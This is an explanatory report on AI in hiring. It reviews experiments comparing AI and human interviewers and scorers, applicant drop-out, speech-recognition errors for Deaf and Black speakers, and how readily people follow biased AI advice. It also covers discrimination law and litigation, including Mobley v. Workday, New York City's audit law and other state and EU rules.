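Applicants who answered a survey gave AI and human interviews similar ratings overall but found the AI less natural. In the AI group, 3.3% reported feeling discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human group. The difference is encouraging, but only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it, and the human figure is based on about 20 complaints. The survey also measured what applicants felt, not whether recruiters treated men and women equally when making offers.

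In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to continue with an AI, and in 7% the system failed. The AI group did better overall even though the results in the table include these applicants. An employer could probably improve the results further by offering them a human interviewer. Recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

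Letting applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer can also hurt some of them. Those who picked the AI scored slightly lower on the tests, averaging 3.1 out of 6 for language compared with 3.4 for those who picked a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, weaker applicants do worse when employers treat the choice as a sign of ability than when employers assign interviewers at random. A strong applicant who picks the AI because she works during the day could lose too, because an employer that knows only the group averages will mark her down.

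### Why asynchronous interviews put people off

Avery and colleagues, who compared AI and human scores of recorded interviews, also tested whether an asynchronous interview makes people give up on an application. They randomly divided the 3,296 applicants for their three technology jobs into groups. Everyone received an email saying that they had passed the first stage, but the next step differed:

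| Next step | Applicants who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 85% |
| Take a live interview on Zoom | 68% |
| Record answers to five questions | 40% |

The asynchronous interview cut the number of people who continued by 53% compared with the link. Clicking a link takes only seconds, so the live interview is a fairer comparison. Only 94 people were in the live interview group, but the 28-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

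The recording seems to have put applicants off much more than the AI did. When invited to record answers, applicants were told whether software or people would score those answers. The completion rate was about 3 percentage points lower with AI scoring, which could be chance, and 6 points lower when the employer asked for video instead of audio.

In a separate experiment, the researchers showed 606 people with relevant skills an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. People who saw the recorded version guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for the live version. They also rated the process less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8). People who expected more competition or less fairness were less willing to complete the interview. But the two groups expected similar pay and effort, so laziness is not a good explanation for the dropouts.

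People who were told that the employer had invited 75% of applicants rated their likelihood of taking part at 6.5 out of 10, while those told that it had invited 3% rated theirs at 8.5. An employer could therefore reduce the competition by asking fewer people to record answers, and tell them how many it had asked.

Strong applicants dropped out almost as often as others. Among those whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link but only 44% completed a recorded interview, compared with 40% of all applicants. Women and men were about equally likely to click the link, but women were 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recording. There was no similar gap by race.

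### How AI and human scores differed

The AI tool in Avery and colleagues' study ranked women and under-represented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic applicants) higher than the recruiters did:

| Group | All who completed | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter | AI's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% | 42% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% | 42% |

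The AI saw only transcripts, while recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, so only the recruiters could react to a face or a voice. That could explain some of the difference. A shortlist with more women isn't necessarily more accurate, though. The AI's scores predicted later job outcomes about equally well for men and women, and for different racial groups, but they could still be consistently too high for one of the groups.

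Avery and colleagues found three weaknesses in the recruiters' scoring:

- First impressions carried over. Recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. The recruiters' later scores added almost nothing to the prediction of who would find a new job.
- Scores changed with the time of day. Recruiters gave higher scores in the evening than in the late morning, and their later scores predicted less.
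- Recruiters used little of the scale. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, and so many applicants tied that the scores couldn't separate the top tenth from the top quarter.

These results may not apply to recruiters elsewhere, because they come from only four recruiters at one firm, who each scored about 250 interviews. An employer could reduce the first problem without AI by having a different person score each answer.

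Neither the AI's scores nor the recruiters' scores predicted applicants' later job outcomes well, although the AI's did better. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. The AI's scores explained about 2% of the variation in this outcome, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6%. In a direct comparison, the AI's advantage was only weakly significant.

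A new job on LinkedIn is also a crude measure of success, since it includes moves to worse jobs and leaves out people who stayed in good ones. Some people don't update their profiles, though the results were similar among those who had recently been active on the site. Many large companies used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have found work because the same software gave them a high score elsewhere. The score would then have predicted new jobs partly because other employers relied on it.

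### AI reports for recruiters

An AI interview can also help recruiters decide whom to interview themselves. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this, first described under the title *Better Together*. They used an AI interviewer made by the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the four researchers work. The interviewer spends 30 to 40 minutes asking about the skills a job requires and gives programmers a short coding task. The recruiter then receives a report that rates each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".

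The first experiment covered 1,108 people who had already completed the AI interview for one of four technical jobs. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw the AI report and recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people, and a hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had picked them interviewed the 108 who turned up. If those who didn't turn up are counted as failures, 46% of the people chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. Since everyone had completed the AI interview, differences in motivation can't explain the gap.

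The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job. The platform invited a random 25,536 to an AI interview and sent the rest straight to recruiters. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group, and 19 from the AI group (54%) passed the final interview, compared with 12 from the other group (34%). A difference of seven people could easily be chance, although the evidence is stronger after adjusting for the finalists' résumé scores and other characteristics. Recruiters also had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from in the AI group, which the researchers calculate could alone account for up to about 4.5 points of the 20-point gap in pass rates.

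The AI report seems to help most when a résumé contains little information. In the first experiment, recruiters who had the report chose people with lower résumé scores but better ratings for technical skills. Aka and colleagues also looked at 4,372 earlier candidates. When a program using conventional information compared a junior candidate who had passed a final interview with one who had failed, it ranked the successful one higher 62% of the time. Adding the AI report raised this to 79%. For more senior jobs the improvement was smaller, from 78% to 86%. A beginner who can program but has not worked for an impressive employer could therefore gain a good deal.

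Some of the applicants who lose out in AI interviews are those who exaggerate their skills. About 21% of the applicants who completed the AI interview in the second experiment listed a required skill on their résumé but got the lowest rating for it. An independent programmer reviewed 60 of the transcripts and agreed with the AI on 96% of the skills.

The researchers had no data on how well people did the job, so these results still depend on a manager's opinion in an interview. In the second experiment, only 25% of the people invited to the AI interview completed it. Recruiters could have shortlisted the others from their résumés but in practice didn't, so people who skipped the interview were effectively rejected.

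### Fair scores and a smaller pool

A tool can treat everyone who completes an interview fairly even if the interview has driven many capable people away. Suppose 100 capable people apply for ten jobs. If 68 of them take a live interview, each of those 68 has about a 15% chance of a job. If 40 complete a recorded interview instead, each of those 40 has a 25% chance. The recorded interview helps those willing to do it at the expense of those who aren't. The employer hires ten people either way, so it can lose its best applicants without noticing.

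Whether a group gains overall depends on both how many of its members drop out and how the rest are scored. By a rough calculation from Avery and colleagues' figures, of every 100 women invited to record answers, about 37 did so and 12 reached the AI's top quarter. Of every 100 men invited, about 42 recorded answers and 9 reached the top quarter. If recruiters had chosen the same number of people from the same recordings, they would have picked about 8 of the women and 11 of the men. The AI's higher scores for women more than made up for their higher dropout rate, although about 63 of every 100 women invited were never scored because they didn't record answers.

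Applicants who drop out may not want the job very much. Aka and colleagues found that five months later, 16% of applicants who had skipped the AI interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had completed and failed it. They suggest that people who complete the interview are searching harder. That is plausible for many online applicants, who may have applied with one click. But someone who cares for small children may also struggle to find 40 quiet minutes, and may take longer to find a job for the same reason. Résumé quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, so the data don't distinguish applicants with little interest from those with little time.

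The 75% dropout rate isn't directly comparable with the losses in Avery and colleagues' experiment, because Aka and colleagues didn't ask the other applicants to do anything. Some of the 75% might have ignored any email. Few studies look at the whole process at once. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) selected 40 works on AI in recruitment and found none that tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

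### Deaf applicants, accents and bad connections

An AI interview usually depends on software that turns speech into text. Researchers measure its mistakes with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

If an applicant speaks 200 words and the software gets 20 wrong, misses 8 and adds 2, the word error rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. If a tool scores only the transcript, an accent can't affect the score directly, but any transcription errors are scored as part of the applicant's answer.

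Speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial systems. The technology has improved since then, so the rates are probably lower now, but an employer would need to test its own system to know whether the gap has closed. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Robin Zhao and colleagues in which several systems did ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and got about half their words wrong.

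The complaint concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for the software company Intuit for five tax seasons. She had earned a bonus every year and spent three seasons helping to lead a team of about 400 tax advisers. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion, and Intuit asked her to complete a video interview on HireVue's platform. The ACLU says Intuit didn't provide the human-typed captions she asked for. According to Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, many of the questions had no subtitles. Intuit turned her down, and its feedback advised her to "practice active listening".

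The ACLU filed the complaint with state and federal agencies in March 2025, arguing that HireVue's software was likely to transcribe her speech badly and give her a low score. The complaint says Intuit already knew about the problem, because the speech software that monitored its calls had wrongly shown her departing from her script. Intuit had responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat.

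Both companies told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit". HireVue's chief executive said Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, transcription errors can't have lowered D.K.'s score in this interview. But that would not resolve the complaint about captions, because a deaf applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage whoever scores the answers. The résumé experiments showed that human recruiters also penalise applicants who disclose a disability, so replacing the software with a recruiter wouldn't guarantee fair treatment.

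Less is known about how AI interviews affect applicants with non-native accents or poor connections. Most of Jabarian and Henkel's applicants spoke good English, which the jobs required, and the researchers describe the Philippine accent as close to an American one. Their results are therefore little evidence about applicants whose accents are harder for the software to process. Phone problems spoiled about 10% of the human interviews and 11% of the AI ones, and system failures affected another 7% of the AI group. These averages don't show whether some kinds of applicants were cut off more often than others.

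Employers could reduce these errors by letting applicants correct their transcripts before scoring, or answer in writing if the job doesn't depend on speech. They could also have a person listen to the recording when the software gives its transcript a low confidence score. A deaf applicant needs accurate captions in place before the interview starts, because correcting the transcript afterwards won't help if she misunderstood the question.

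## Do human review, bias audits and discrimination law protect applicants?

An applicant usually can't tell whether software misjudged her, so she depends on a recruiter, an auditor or a court to catch the mistake. So far they have caught few mistakes. People tend to go along with biased advice, few employers have published audits, and no court has yet decided whether a major vendor's software discriminated.

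### When a person makes the final choice

Most employers that use AI in hiring say that a person reviews its rejections. In a 2024 survey cited by Wilson and colleagues, 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer notices when the AI's advice is bad, so Wilson and colleagues tested whether people do.

The researchers recruited 528 people online in the US and showed each one a job description and five male candidates. Participants had four minutes to pick three for an interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two white and two from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). The fifth was clearly unqualified, which helped hide the purpose of the study. Participants who didn't pick him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two.

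Participants chose first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations, some neutral and some biased. The moderate bias towards white candidates matched what the researchers had measured in three real models. These are the results for the better-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
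| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants corrected about a tenth of the AI's severe bias and none of its moderate bias. Even those who called its recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI never favoured them. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

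The four candidates were equally good, so following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. Recruiters who choose between unequal candidates and are held responsible for the result might resist more. But a moderate bias is hard to notice in a few decisions, both for the participants and for a recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time. Without advice, the participants treated the groups equally, unlike employers in the résumé experiments. A fair tool could therefore improve on biased recruiters' decisions, if they follow fair advice as readily as the participants followed biased advice.

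The University of Washington (2025) overstated the evidence when it reported that bias dropped by 13% if participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to look for unconscious associations. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect, but none of the comparisons between specific conditions was significant. For better-paid jobs, taking the test first raised participants' preference for Black and Hispanic candidates by about 13%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing fewer Asian candidates for low-paid jobs, which does little to help Asian applicants.

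Researchers writing for Brookings argue that rules requiring human review are not enough. A more promising approach is to have recruiters record their own judgement before they see the software's. The recruiters in Cowgill's study made the same choice as the model much less often when they didn't know what it had chosen, so this approach would at least show the employer where the recruiter's judgement and the software's differ.

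### How an adverse-impact claim works

Applicants can sue over adverse impact, which lawyers usually call disparate impact, under the doctrine that began with *Griggs v. Duke Power*. A claim about race or sex has three steps. Suppose an employer's software advances 40% of men and 24% of women for a warehouse job:

1. The applicant identifies the practice, here the software's score, and shows that it causes a substantial disparity. The impact ratio of 0.6 would help her, if the numbers are too large for chance to explain.
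2. The employer must then show that the score is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, for example with a study in which high scorers worked better.
3. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity, such as dropping one part of the test.

A vendor can't answer such a claim just by saying that its model isn't given applicants' race or sex. Software should make the third step easier than it is with human recruiters, since an expert can change the model and score the same applicants again. The first step is harder, because an applicant knows only her own result and often doesn't know whether software scored her.

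Age discrimination claims are weaker. The employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the applicant can't win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give adverse-impact enforcement low priority. According to the order, the adverse-impact doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, had already removed its AI guidance from its website. In September 2025 it told staff to close nearly all pending complaints based only on adverse impact.

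The order didn't change the statutes, and applicants can still sue. But the EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court, while an individual has to find a lawyer and file a plausible claim first. The EEOC's withdrawal therefore particularly hurts people whom software rejected.

The agency can still pursue deliberate discrimination, which is sometimes easier to prove when software carries it out. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC suit alleging that its system automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had noticed the problem when she reapplied with a later birth date and got an interview. A model that has learned to mark down signs of age contains no explicit age cutoff, so statistics are needed to reveal the bias.

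### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of adverse-impact law against hiring software is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, a recruiting software vendor, filed in February 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. Some rejections came within hours, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting.

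A hundred rejections prove little by themselves. If each application had the average success rate on Greenhouse, 5 hires per 1,000 applications, about 61% of people who applied for 100 jobs would get none of them. But according to the plaintiffs, Workday's customers made more than 27 million job offers from 356 million applications in 2024, or about 76 per 1,000. At that rate, fewer than one person in 2,000 would get no offers from 100 applications. The likelihood of 100 rejections depends on which jobs he applied for, so his lawyers need data on many applicants.

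Workday first argued that discrimination law covers employers and so didn't apply to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). She reasoned that Workday's customers had allegedly handed it a traditional hiring task, rejecting applicants, and that its software was "participating in the decision-making process" rather than mechanically applying the employer's criteria. If vendors couldn't be liable, employers and vendors could each blame the other. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate.

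In May 2025 Lin let people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 join the age claim as a group, known as a collective. Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, but Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which labels an applicant's match with the job from "strong" to "low". Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), did not decide whether the software discriminates. Mobley had to meet only what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar". The immediate effect was a notice inviting possible members to join. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

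Lin let the adverse-impact claims continue in March 2026, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). Workday also argues that the federal age law allows employees, but not applicants, to bring such claims, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view in other cases. Lin rejected Workday's argument. In July she refused to let the company appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could still defeat the age claims on a later appeal, even if its software does put older applicants at a disadvantage.

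The plaintiffs struggled to get evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday didn't lose this protection by telling the public that it tests for bias. Workday also didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no right to obtain those data on demand, even though some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for them. It did have to hand over demographic reports on its own staff, whom it hires with the same tools.

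On 22 June 2026 Lin extended the case under California law, Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She held that Workday can be directly liable for what it does on employers' behalf from its Californian headquarters, wherever the applicants live. She also allowed a claim that the software treats medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for illness. She struck out a new theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the tools in its own hiring, since the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add it. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

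In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed those classes and, in a separate filing, asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which is based on the court papers, reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Each employer chooses whether to turn on the disputed features, and its recruiters choose whom to reject.

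Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that the software still influences hiring when a recruiter makes the final decision. But how much recruiters relied on a label is a question of fact for each employer, and the answer probably varies among the more than 11,500 organisations that use Workday. The three disputed features also came from two companies and were trained on different data, which makes it harder to treat all the applicants as victims of one practice.

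Workday has a stronger argument about the evidence. It says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no sign that its AI scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they obtained don't include it. If that is right, the plaintiffs haven't yet got past the first step of an adverse-impact claim, partly because hundreds of employers hold the useful data.

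Workday also makes a weaker argument, that members of the collective describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. People join such a suit because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would use the rejection rates of all applicants at both kinds of employer.

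Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few could afford to, because each would need expert analysis of thousands of other people's applications to prove a disparity.

### The right to see a score

In January 2026, two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, took a different legal approach and sued Eightfold in a California court. Eightfold's software rates how well applicants match a job. The two rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for governing credit checks, and on a similar state law.

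The federal law also covers reports that a company supplies to employers about a person's character or other personal traits. An employer must get the applicant's permission before it obtains such a report, and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She can then dispute errors. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold compiles such reports, with a score from 0 to 5, and that applicants never see them. Eightfold says it uses only information that candidates share or its customers provide, and denies collecting data from social media.

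If the plaintiffs win, applicants would have a right to see their scores without having to prove a disparity or an error. That would help someone whose record wrongly shows that she left a job after one month, but it wouldn't help much if the facts are right and the model gives them too little weight. Whether a match score counts as a report under the Act is also unsettled. The federal consumer finance agency said in 2024 that such scores could count, but withdrew that guidance in 2025.

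### New York City's audit law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. Employers must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. For a tool that gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

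scoring rate = people in the group who score above the overall median ÷ people in the group

Comparing the shares of each group that score above the median can understate the gap among applicants who get interviews. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other are above the median, an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it takes about 6% of one group and 4% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.66. The auditor can also pool data from different jobs and employers, which hid disparities in the pymetrics records. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability.

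In early 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The employers that published nothing may not have broken the law, because some don't use such tools and others can decide that the law doesn't cover theirs. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if employers use the tool's output as the sole criterion, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule a human decision. An employer can therefore decide that it is exempt if its recruiters only "consider" a score, even if they nearly always follow it.

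Employers also have little reason to fear the fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that the city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Many applicants wouldn't know there was anything to complain about. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

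### Rules elsewhere

Other governments have passed broader rules, several of which haven't started yet:

| Place | Main rule for hiring software | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California (civil rights rules) | Discrimination law covers automated systems; employers keep records for four years | October 2025 |
| Illinois | No AI that has a discriminatory effect; employers must tell applicants when they use AI | January 2026 |
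| Connecticut | An employer can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim | October 2026 |
| California (privacy rules) | Larger businesses give notice and, with exceptions, a way to opt out | January 2027 |
| Colorado | Notice, an explanation of a rejection and a route to human review | January 2027 |
| European Union | Checks on data, accuracy and human oversight | December 2027 |

Colorado had passed a stricter law in 2024 that required reasonable care to prevent discrimination and an impact assessment for each system. After businesses objected, legislators postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026 with the version in the table. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though a presidential order can't repeal them.

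Mills calls Connecticut's provision the strictest on employer liability in any US state. It stops employers from blaming the software as a defence, but its practical effect may be modest because that was never a good defence under federal law.

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. The developer must document the system, test it and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign competent staff to oversee it and tell applicants that it is being used. The Act mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but making a recruiter aware of this tendency doesn't eliminate it. The developer's and employer's duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to delay them by 16 months. The Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, which also covers job interviews, has applied since February 2025.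 EU data protection law already limits decisions made entirely by machine.

### What employers object to

An audit costs roughly the same whether a company hires ten people a year or ten thousand, so small firms pay far more per hire. A small firm could avoid the expense by having a manager skim the applications instead, which requires no audit. If the manager is more biased than the software, the audit rule makes applicants worse off. New York lets employers share one audit, which is much cheaper, but the pooled data are weak evidence about any one employer.

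Employers also object to being liable for tools they can't inspect. Brian Patterson, a lawyer at Bracewell (2025), says that employers must validate any AI they use to screen or rank applicants, because it counts as a selection tool, but that most such tools are "black boxes" that are nearly impossible to test as required. A large company can demand a contract that makes the vendor share information and cover the costs of lawsuits, but a small one usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

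An employer needs to see inside a model to find the cause of a disparity, but it can detect one from records of which applicants the model recommended and which groups applicants belong to. A company with thousands of applicants could calculate impact ratios for each job and stop using a tool with poor ratios. A firm with 40 applicants can't distinguish bias from chance, so only the vendor has enough data to run the test.

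Employers that do test for bias also worry that the results could help someone sue them. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to keep the results private by having lawyers direct the testing, as Workday did. California's civil rights rules, however, give employers a reason to disclose the results. The rules let a court consider an employer's efforts to test for bias, but the employer would have to show what it found to get credit for those efforts.
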